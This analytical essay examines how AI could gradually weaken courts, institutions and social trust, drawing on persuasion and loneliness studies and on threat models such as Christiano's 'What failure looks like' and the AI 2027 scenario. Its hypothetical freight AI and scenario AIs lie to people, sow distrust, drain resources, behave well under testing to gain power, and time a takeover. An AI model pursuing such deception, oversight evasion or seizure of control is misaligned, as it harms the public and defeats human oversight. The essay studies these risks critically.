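Court delays favour the party that can afford to wait. For a haulier paying 10 per cent interest on an overdraft, a £10,000 claim that takes four years to decide is worth about £6,800 today. If the freight AI owes the money, it can offer £7,000 and expect the haulier to accept. The AI could cause a court backlog without filing anything itself, by giving every customer a free tool for writing complaints. It could then offer the court a system for sorting them, which would let it decide which complaints about freight charges a judge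 saw first.

Fake comments have already flooded an American regulator. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission consulted the public about its rules for internet providers and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for about 8.5 million, and one college student had generated most of the rest with simple software. Today's language models could word each comment differently, making the fakes much harder to filter out.

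The evidence from courts is less clear. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* discusses a working paper that contains hints that AI may be helping people go to court without a lawyer, although the paper doesn't conclude this. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, doubt that better AI will lower the cost of justice by itself, partly because American rules restrict who may provide legal services. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology adds that the outcome of a case often depends on which side's work is better, so the benefits may cancel out if AI makes both sides more productive. Both sides might simply file more documents for the judge to read.

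Courts could use AI to decide cases faster, or charge fees that discourage frivolous claims, but fees also keep out poor people with good claims. New rules also take time, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that democratic feedback and regulation work over years or decades, while technology changes much faster.

### Harm from AI that works as intended

Hartzog and Silbey think the AI tools already in use are enough to ruin institutions, even when the tools work as designed and nobody misuses them. They make three criticisms of these tools.

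The first is that AI undermines expertise. Hartzog and Silbey argue that an organisation is worse off even when AI gets things right, because the organisation stops valuing the people who could do the work and loses the know-how that one employee normally passes to the next. When AI gets things wrong, someone has to find and fix the mistake.

Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI removes chances to question decisions. If an insurer's software rejects a medical bill, the patient learns that the cost has gone up but not which rule the software applied or whether there was a good reason for it. The patient can't contest a rule they can't see, and the insurer's staff have no occasion to ask whether it is fair. Software also lacks the reasons a person might have for defying an instruction. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to report an apparent American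 missile attack in 1983, correctly judging it a false alarm.

Finally, Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI isolates people from the colleagues they would otherwise have to persuade, teach and put up with. They cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. About half of the respondents who had received workslop thought the sender less capable and less reliable as a result.

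Hartzog and Silbey call AI "a death sentence for civic institutions", which is a far stronger claim than their evidence supports. Much of that evidence consists of examples, surveys and older sociology, and none of it measures how fast an institution declines after adopting AI. They also claim that AI can only recombine what it has learned and rarely produces an original idea, which further progress could easily disprove. Their point about know-how would still hold, because a more capable AI would give an organisation even less reason to train people. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the cognitive scientist Marcus praises their paper but thinks its critique applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI.

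Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a reply in January 2026. In its abstract, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints, he asks what Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with. They seem to have in mind courts, universities and newspapers as these ought to be, whereas real ones are often slow, expensive and closed to most people. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all. Perlman wants people to examine particular uses of AI in particular institutions, and to count the benefits as well as the costs. (He disclosed that Anthropic's Claude had helped to draft the reply. That makes his question no worse.)

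Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, sees the dispute as one about method. Perlman uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as favouring precaution because the loss would be catastrophic and irreversible. Horwitz also suspects that AI is speeding up a decline that began earlier. In 2020, before today's chatbots existed, a staff revolt at the New York Times helped force out the editor of its opinion pages, which he takes as a sign that people had already stopped respecting institutional roles.

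Perlman's question compares services, so it leaves out what happens if an AI later turns against its users. It is the right question to ask about any single tool, and at the start it would have favoured the freight AI, because the ministries the AI replaced were slower and cost more. But people could complain about a slow ministry, replace its head and hire better staff, and they can't do any of this with a fast system that only the AI can run.

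The damage Hartzog and Silbey describe could come from thousands of separate tools from different suppliers, without a central AI. Such tools would probably damage institutions indiscriminately, because none of them benefits from a weak court. The freight AI would be more selective, maintaining only the institutions that raised its revenue or protected its position. If the offices that could restrain the AI were declining much faster than the ones it used, that would be some evidence that a central AI was causing the decline.

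### Keeping institutions able to resist

Hartzog and Silbey quote three conditions that the researchers Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson set for using AI in a bureaucracy: named people must remain accountable for decisions, staff must be able to verify that the system works correctly, and officials should keep AI out of any task where it would weaken the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its care for what the public has entrusted to it. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that organisations under pressure to save time and money would follow these rules for long, which is a good reason to put the rules into law and budgets instead of relying on organisations to restrain themselves.

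The second condition requires staff who can do the work themselves. The ministry could run one region's freight without the AI for four weeks a year and publish the results. If those weeks cost 30 per cent more than usual, they would add about 2.3 per cent to that region's annual bill. Four weeks may not be enough to maintain the staff's skills. In the Polish clinics, doctors still did nearly half of the examinations without the AI after it was introduced, but detection in those examinations fell. The Norwegian results are more encouraging, but neither study tested a skill that people used for only one month a year. Parliament would at least learn every year whether it could still switch the AI off.

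Auditors need their own source of information and their own money. An audit office that gets its data from the freight AI can check only whether the AI's figures add up. One that gets its budget through the treasury is open to pressure, because the AI handles the state's payments and could pay the auditors late. Parliament could give the office a separate account, its own meters and inspectors, and AI tools from a different supplier. It would also have to let the office publish findings without a minister's permission.

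Keeping the government dependent on citizens' money is harder, because people whose work no longer pays have little to tax. Economists have suggested that oil states could get around this by paying their oil revenue to citizens and then taxing part of it back. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but it has no state income tax to take any of it back. A government that had to collect its budget from millions of people would need their cooperation again, and they would see how much it took. In the example country, the money would also have to reach citizens through banks that the freight AI did not run.

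## How trust and shared knowledge could be used up

A haulier and a port manager who have dealt honestly with each other for years rarely need a court or an auditor. Social trust saves them from checking every deal. The whole society benefits from it, but nobody owns it, so people who damage it suffer little of the harm.

Suppose a thief in the example country uses AI to imitate a warehouse manager's voice and talks a driver into handing over £2,000 worth of copper. When the story gets around, 5,000 hauliers start ringing back to confirm their orders, which takes each of them ten minutes a day. At £20 an hour, this costs them about £17,000 a day in total. The cost continues long after the theft, because any haulier who went back to trusting phone calls would become the next target.

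Trust renews itself through use, because each deal that goes well gives both sides a reason to check less next time. People who check everything never find out who would have been honest anyway, so distrust can outlast the dishonesty that caused it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) includes social trust networks among the systems that many small disruptions could weaken until a modest shock causes a collapse, though nobody has measured how weak they would have to become.

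### When a channel stops being worth reading

The essay series *AI as a civilizational risk* gave an early account of how AI could use up trust. It uses the term "anti-economy" for activity that benefits one party but causes greater harm, spread across everybody else. Spam is its clearest example, since the sender gains a little by wasting thousands of people's time. The series also describes "signal pollution", in which messages lose their meaning as machines produce them. A long personal letter used to show that somebody had spent an hour on it, but a machine can write one in a second. People then turn to signals that are harder to fake, such as meeting in person, or do business only with relatives.

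In this invented example, reading a message costs the reader 1 and a genuine message is worth 5. If a share p of the messages is genuine, reading one is worthwhile on average as long as

5p − 1 ≥ 0

so at least 20 per cent of the messages have to be genuine. The table shows what readers gain from a channel that carries 100 genuine messages a day.

| False messages | Share genuine | Readers' total gain |
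|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 400 |
| 100 | 50% | 300 |
| 300 | 25% | 100 |
| 400 | 20% | 0 |

Any more false messages would make reading a waste of time, so people would leave, and the genuine senders would lose their audience although they had done nothing wrong. If believing a false message caused the reader a further loss of 2, about 43 per cent of messages would need to be genuine for reading to be worthwhile, and 134 false messages would be enough to make people leave.

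The spammers also lose when the channel closes, but they keep sending because each one gains from another message and most of the damage falls on others.

The series is more useful for these ideas than for its forecasts. It puts the chance that Western civilisation collapses at 31 per cent by 2033 and 92 per cent by 2070 if nobody deals with the problem. These figures are the author's judgement and don't come from a model. The series also treats the fall in US life expectancy, to about 76 years in 2021, as a possible sign of lasting decline. Life expectancy had recovered to 78.4 years by 2023, which is some evidence against that reading.

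### What changes when one AI carries the messages

*AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 2/6* belongs to a series that is mainly about AI controlled by companies and governments. It warns that a few organisations have far more power than anyone else to change people's behaviour. A government could fill online debate with bots that pose as citizens. By promoting some topics and burying others, the bots could mislead people about what their neighbours think without converting anyone. People with a reasonable complaint might conclude that nobody shared it, and people the bots attacked might come to resent their fellow citizens.

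Rival AIs might limit the damage, for instance if a social network's system blocked a government's bots. The series concludes that they might prevent some of the worst abuses but would still do harm overall. Trust and shared knowledge could therefore erode without a centralised AI, though centralisation would change how it happens.

If the freight AI carried most business messages in the example country, it would have a reason to block other people's spam, which wastes time that hauliers could spend on deliveries. If it wanted to deceive people itself, it would also have a reason, like the settled bandit, to stop before they gave up on the channel. With 390 false messages a day, readers in the example would still gain 10, so they would keep reading. They would lose nearly all the channel's benefit, but the channel would never collapse and so might never cause a scandal.

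Relying on one AI could also make errors harder to discover. If three independent newspapers are each wrong about a port closure 10 per cent of the time, all three will be wrong together only 0.1 per cent of the time. If all three get their information from the freight AI, and it is wrong just as often, they will be wrong together 10 per cent of the time, and comparing them will not reveal the error. People would then lose most of the shared knowledge that comes from checking one account against another. Institutions that certify facts, such as statistics offices, would help only if they collected their own data.

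The AI could also raise people's trust in it while lowering their trust in one another. When a delivery is late, it could tell the haulier that the port was slow and tell the port operator that the haulier set off late. Each would have a small grievance against the other but none against the AI, which had apologised to both. Because the AI handles their correspondence, they might never compare accounts and discover the lie.

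### When distrust would pay

An AI with no regard for people would damage trust only if it gained from the damage. Suppose hauliers and their customers do £10 billion of business a year, and the freight AI takes a fee of half a per cent, or £50 million. It then spreads enough suspicion to destroy a tenth of the business, which costs it £5 million a year in fees. But half of the remaining £9 billion is now between people who no longer trust each other, and they pay the AI a further 1 per cent, or £45 million, to guarantee their deals. The AI ends up £40 million a year better off, while hauliers and their customers do £1 billion less business.

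If the AI took a third of all the business instead, the same suspicion would cost it £333 million, and it would do better to keep trust high. As with taxes, a larger stake in the economy would make the AI more careful. (All these figures are invented.)

The freight AI's actual goal gives it further reasons to protect some kinds of trust. False reports from hauliers about their loads and arrival times would spoil its forecasts, and so would rumours that lead to panic buying. It would therefore try to keep people honest with it and calm about supplies.

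But trust also helps people act together. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* warns that a decline in trust in credible sources could hamper cooperation and collective action. An AI that feared organised resistance would benefit if the people most likely to resist, such as hauliers and dockers planning a joint strike, became suspicious of one another. Surveys that ask whether most people can be trusted could easily miss this suspicion, because trust between friends, or between shops and their customers, might not change.

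### How well AI persuades

Deceiving people on this scale would require an AI that is good at persuasion. The strongest evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

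The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinions, compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

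The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. As part of their coaching, they practised against the AI and used a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p.

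AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it provides. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages about as long as a debater's, sent about as slowly, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

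These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and someone who can leave the conversation may be much harder to persuade. The freight AI would have an easier task in this respect, because hauliers have to read its messages to get work, and it could repeat them every day. But hauliers might be more suspicious of an AI that sets their charges.

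Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could give its suppliers power even if everyone had equal access to it, because a supplier can decide which positions its models argue for. If the hauliers' association and the transport ministry both used the freight AI to prepare their cases on freight charges, it could give one side a weaker case without either side knowing. But the experiments measured opinions and donations, so they don't show that AI could make people trust one another less.

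### Whether people would need each other less

Trust could also decline without deception if people stopped asking one another for help. A new haulier who would once have asked an older colleague about a difficult port gets a better answer from the AI, so the two never get to know each other. *Varieties of Doom* goes further and suggests that machines might eventually satisfy every human desire better than another person could.

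The most relevant trial so far, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ), and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the study among the 442 people who answered a further survey. In written answers, about 8 per cent of the two-week group said they had turned to people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI.

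The effect was small, and neither mood nor general well-being changed significantly. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations could have influenced the results. Complying with the two-week ban also earned a bonus of $80, compared with less than $6 for the one-day ban. About 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the main study, compared with 74 per cent of the other group. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this and got similar results. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a change in how people live.

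Trials of AI designed to keep people company have found less effect on loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The trial found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness or in relationships with other people. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing a one-sentence diary. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9 per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The AI expressed more empathy than the human partners and improved students' mood, but students were more likely to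 show care in return when texting a person.

People can become attached to AI without benefiting from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make it friendlier for some people and colder for others. The friendlier versions left people about 6 points out of 100 sadder when conversations ended, and keener to have AI companionship in future. The friendlier versions made no detectable difference to people's emotional health, loneliness or social connections.

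Flattering AI may make people less satisfied with their social lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans that compared an AI that affirmed people's views with a neutral one. People who talked to the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with their social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to the neutral one. However, they spent just as much time with other people and felt no less understood by them. In a separate test with 500 people, 55 per cent preferred the flattering AI to a neutral one and one that challenged them, so an AI company that followed its customers' preferences might make its models more flattering.

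Studies of heavier or longer use report worse outcomes but are harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. However, lonely people may use it more, and the study had no comparison group without AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being, but only 439 of its 1,182 participants answered again about a year later. A review of this research, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, finds evidence that AI displaces human contact for some groups of users, but no estimate of the effect on a whole population.

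This evidence makes it plausible that practical help from AI slightly reduces contact between people. The freight AI could weaken trust in this way only if less contact leads people to trust strangers less, which none of the trials tested.

### Reasons to expect trust to hold

People can protect themselves from false messages by learning to discount what they read. Many people already ignore calls from unknown numbers, and so miss some calls from hospitals. In the message example, discounting keeps readers from being fooled, but the channel stops being useful sooner. People also have to know what to discount, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could not tell which claims were false. Earlier research cited in their paper found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

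Better filters offer more hope. By most estimates, spam has made up around half of all email for years, yet email is still useful because filters catch most of it. A filter that stopped 90 per cent of false messages would let the channel in the example survive 4,000 of them instead of 400. If an AI assistant also cut the cost of reading each message from 1 to 0.1, the channel could survive about 49,000. Digital signatures can prove that an order came from the warehouse's account, which would have stopped the copper thief. But the freight AI runs that account, so its false messages would carry valid signatures, and people could hardly rely on a filter that it also ran.

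AI can correct false beliefs as well as spread them. In 2024, the psychologist Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that discussing a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo reduced believers' confidence in it by about a fifth on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work in which AI persuaded people to adopt such beliefs, so the result depends on the AI's goal. They also found large differences in accuracy between models, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders. Several competing AIs could therefore help people catch falsehoods from any one of them, as long as the AIs did not share the same errors or goals.

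Trust was also falling in some countries long before today's chatbots existed. In the US General Social Survey, the share of adults who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018. In Gallup's polls, about 70 per cent of Americans trusted the news media in the 1970s, compared with 32 per cent in 2016 and 28 per cent in 2025. Anyone who blames chatbots for a further fall therefore has to show that it goes beyond the existing trend.

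Trust can also recover. In Danish surveys, the share of people who said that most people can be trusted rose from 47 per cent in 1979 to 79 per cent in 2009. Researchers attribute this partly to better education and to growing confidence in state institutions. Such confidence would be hard to build in a country where the freight AI had weakened the courts and the tax office.

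## Whether the decline would be slow, and whether people would stop it

Trust in Denmark took thirty years to rise, and a decline at the same pace would give people decades to notice and respond. The argument about erosion therefore holds only if the AI does better by draining people slowly than by seizing everything, and if people fail to respond in that time.

### Why an AI might not seize power

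The most obvious reason for an AI to hold back is that it still needs people. The freight AI can't repair a crane or run a chip factory, so a seizure that drove the technicians out would also stop the computers it runs on. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says this dependence would end with a "self-sufficient" AI, one with the mines, factories, chip plants and robots to maintain itself and keep growing even if a plague killed everyone. The interview grew out of a public disagreement about when such systems will exist.

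Failure could also cost the AI everything it has. Suppose full control would be worth 5 units a year to the freight AI, while draining brings in 3. With a discount factor of 0.95, control is worth 100 in total and draining is worth 60. If a failed attempt meant being switched off for good, the AI would prefer draining to an immediate seizure unless the attempt had a better than 60 per cent chance of success. (These figures are invented.)

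The AI may also be too weak to win an open conflict. The freight AI can delay a general's salary, but it can't stop his soldiers from cutting the power to a data centre. It could still drain the country using only the powers that ministers have already given it.

Finally, an AI might drain people's resources without planning to take power. It would pursue a target that harms them, and they would lose a little more each year as it got better at meeting it.

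### Decline without a plan

Paul Christiano gave the best-known account of such a decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He first distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. It is likewise easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and to increase someone's wealth on paper than their control over resources.

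Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can search through far more strategies than people can. Companies would use profit as a stand-in for value to their customers, and would eventually earn it mostly through manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Shareholders who tried to do good with the profits would have advisers who only made them feel they had succeeded. Police would reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. New laws would seem to address people's problems while making those problems harder to see.

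For a while, people could correct these failures. If the freight AI met a punctuality target by quoting longer delivery times, ministers could cap the times. If it then refused loads for remote farms, they could forbid that. But the rules would eventually become too complicated for people to manage without another AI, which would have its own measurable target.

Christiano calls this kind of decline "going out with a whimper", and doubts there would be any moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and the growing influence of AI would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Many would sense a problem, but their campaigns for reform would mostly miss the cause. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

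He also describes how the end could come suddenly. Some AI systems might come to seek influence for its own sake. Training would tend to keep them, because they would try to score well as a way to gain influence. Tests might not weed them out either. If people gave more power to systems that seemed well behaved, the best way for an influence-seeking system to gain power would be to act well behaved.

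These systems would make themselves useful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. After that, they would have less reason to cooperate. Christiano thinks such a failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many more. It could also happen without bloodshed, for example if a military leader gave an order and nobody carried it out.

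Smaller failures, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing, might give some warning. But if people were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one, and so might never agree to an expensive remedy.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many goals could lead to such behaviour, but training might instil roughly the right goals before a system was sophisticated enough to fake them. His essay contains no data or timetable. Gray Swan's comparison of reward hacking fits the first half of his account. The wide gap between models fits his prediction that people could correct such failures for a while, but it does not show how long they could continue to do so.

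Like the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, Christiano's needs no centre, because it comes from millions of systems with simple goals.

### Whether a slow phase would only be preparation

Better robots could end the AI's need for people, and the AI could become stronger and more likely to succeed if it tried to seize control. An AI that could plan might therefore use the slow phase to prepare.

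Suppose the freight AI has a 70 per cent chance of seizing control this year and would have a 75 per cent chance next year. Seizing now is worth 70. Waiting is worth about 74, made up of another 3 from draining and 0.95 × 75 from the later attempt, so the AI waits. Once its chance has reached 95 per cent and would rise only to 96, waiting is worth about 94 and seizing is worth 95, so the AI seizes control and the drain ends. As with plunder, the risk of being replaced would make the AI act sooner. If there were a 10 per cent chance that parliament would replace it during the year, waiting at the earlier stage would be worth only about 67, and the AI would seize control at once.

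AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a slow phase of this kind. In one of its two endings, an AI company builds a system called Agent-5, whose real goal is to secure power and resources for the AI that designed it. By December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it instead gives excellent advice, trades favours, and breaks rules only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught.

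Over the next two years, AI-run industrial zones build robots, reaching a million a month by the end of 2028. The American and Chinese AIs then agree to a successor, Consensus-1, which serves the two AIs, though their governments believe it will serve both countries. It has no rival left. It waits unusually long before acting, because more power makes success more certain. In 2030 the robot economy runs out of space, and for about three months it expands around people. Consensus-1 then kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

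In this story, people don't get poorer during the slow phase. They have cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income, and they trust the AI more with each week that passes without treachery. But they lose the ability to refuse it anything. An AI that was preparing to seize control would have good reason to be generous, because overcharging people would provoke audits before it was ready. A visible drain might therefore suggest that the AI had no such plan, but a rising standard of living would not show that people were safe.

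The scenario illustrates a strategy but is not evidence that an AI would adopt it. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting such an AI's moves to predicting a much better chess player's. They say that they considered many other branches and that 2027 was their single most likely year for advanced AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take a similar view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which includes a story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable begins as an advanced reasoning model at a company called Galvanic. It starts with a large set of maths problems, and a global pandemic later comes in several waves, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes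 to a video version of the story. Even in this story, the end is not instantaneous, because Sable has to expand before it can do without people.

A Lawfare review of the book raises the questions of whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The second question matters more for the freight AI. A system could run a treasury for years and do lasting damage in that time, even if it never became strong enough to seize power by force.

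### How a slow loss can end quickly

A drain can also speed up at the end without any change in what the AI does. Take a stock, such as a fishery or a pool of skilled staff, that can grow no larger than 100 and renews itself each year by

0.2 × S × (1 − S/100)

where S is its present size. Renewal is low when the stock is nearly full, because there is little room for growth, and low again when the stock is nearly empty, because little is left to grow from. It reaches its maximum of 5 a year when S is 50.

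If the AI takes 4 a year from a full stock, the stock falls to about 72 and stays there. If it takes 6 a year, renewal can never keep up, and the stock runs out after about 51 years.

| Year | Stock | Net loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 69 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 56 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 46 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 33 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 8 | 4.6 |

For about the first 25 years, the yearly loss shrinks from 6 to 1, but only because renewal is rising towards its maximum while the AI keeps taking 6 a year. Renewal then weakens, and the stock loses more in the fifth decade than in the third and fourth together. A minister who saw only the yearly losses up to year 25 could wrongly announce that the decline was nearly over. The numbers are an illustration, and nobody has shown that courts or trust renew themselves by this formula.

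Even a level of taking that looks sustainable leaves the stock more vulnerable to a shock, as the same formula shows:

| Taken per year | Stock settles at | Stock runs out if a shock pushes it below | Share of a small loss made up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89 | 11 | 14% |
| 4 | 72 | 28 | 9% |
| 4.9 | 57 | 43 | 3% |

If the AI takes 2 a year, the stock can survive a sudden loss of 77. If the AI takes 4.9 a year, a sudden loss of 15 is enough to wipe out the stock, unless the AI then takes less.

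The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a danger of this kind in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the risk comes from an abrupt, large event, such as a superintelligent AI turning the world into paperclips. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived makes it collapse.

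The two hypotheses differ in how the harm spreads. In one, a single superintelligent AI with access to almost everything would cause the disruption, and each gain would make the next one easier. In the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems would damage particular parts of society, and damage to one part would weaken the others.

Her example, a "perfect storm", takes place in 2040. The harms that build up beforehand are abbreviated as MISTER: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and too few new ones have appeared. The richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals can attack power grids through household gadgets.

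Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. People no longer trust their governments or one another, so they can't agree on how to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The earlier harms all make the blackouts harder to recover from.

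Kasirzadeh answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. Covid-19, for example, spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But connections can also speed recovery. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and more than made up the loss the following year, and scientists in several countries developed vaccines within a year. The perfect storm makes a collapse plausible, but it does not establish that the collapse would be permanent, as the sixth premise of the argument about erosion requires.

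The freight AI could leave its country just as exposed without causing any shock. It might take a little less than the country could renew and keep the economy stable for decades, until a drought or a banking crisis caused a collapse.

### Whether society would push back

Jedlička thinks these accounts of slow decline leave out most of what societies do when a new technology threatens them. His August 2026 paper focuses on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that both include feedback only where it makes the danger worse, as when job losses cause unrest and unrest weakens governments. Feedback can also slow a process down, and he sees no good reason to assume that people would not react to their own decline.

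People react to what they believe is happening, and their beliefs can change the outcome, as when a rumour of bankruptcy makes customers empty a sound bank. In the same way, whether the public blames AI for a round of redundancies may matter more than whether AI caused it. Public anger could therefore grow much faster than the actual damage from AI.

The next step is mobilisation, in which shared anger becomes organised action. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against advanced AI and tried to corrupt the data that companies train it on. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often highly skilled, which may make them better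 at organising.

If both sides mobilised, the result could be open conflict. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence because of it. He also points to reactance, psychologists' term for the urge to win back a threatened freedom. An AI that told people what to do all day might provoke it. Others might grow fond of the AI, and he cites a study in which young children formed strong bonds with robots within days.

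Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and regulating markets, the Chinese government tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds, without a single worldwide decline.

Fear of powerful AI might change history before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden change in how society behaves because people expect a technological singularity. If enough people acted on that expectation, they could delay or stop the technology.

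His criticism of the perfect storm scenario is fair, since hardly anyone in it manages to improve anything. Kasirzadeh mentions resistance to surveillance, but only as something that leads governments to watch people more closely. The criticism is less fair to other accounts of slow decline. Christiano, for example, expects popular movements for reform and countries that try to slow down, but argues that they would fail. The disagreement is over how strong the resistance would be and whether it would address the cause of the decline.

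People who resisted machines that threatened their work have both failed and succeeded. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and textile machinery kept spreading. The Swing rioters had more success, according to the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, who judged that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the riots. Both groups could see the machines that were taking their work.

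Jedlička concedes that a gradual decline might go on for a long time before an uprising broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. Societies have often corrected themselves, but he warns against assuming that they always will. He does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

### What could keep people quiet

The losses might not show up in the figures people watch. Suppose the AI's own activity makes up 10 per cent of a country's GDP and grows by 25 per cent a year, while the rest of the economy, which serves people, shrinks by 1 per cent a year. After five years GDP has risen by 16 per cent, although the part that serves people has fallen by about 5 per cent. The government can claim strong growth, and an opposition that talks about decline will seem to have its facts wrong.

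The losses may also be spread too thinly for people to resist them. A drain of £500 million a year, shared among 10 million people, costs each of them £50, which is hardly worth a day's unpaid leave to protest. If the AI pays £20,000 a year to each of 5,000 landowners and engineers, they have a strong reason to attend any hearing and defend it. The drain costs the public five times what these supporters receive, yet the supporters might still win. This strengthens the reply to Jedlička, because it gives his AI-loyalists a reason to organise long before his radicals have one.

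A large public reaction may not stop people from using a misaligned AI. In AI 2027, someone leaks a memo about a misaligned system to the press in October 2027. Congress summons the company's executives, foreign leaders demand a pause, and 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The government sets up a committee with the company, which votes 6 to 4 to keep using the AI because the evidence against it is suggestive but inconclusive and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

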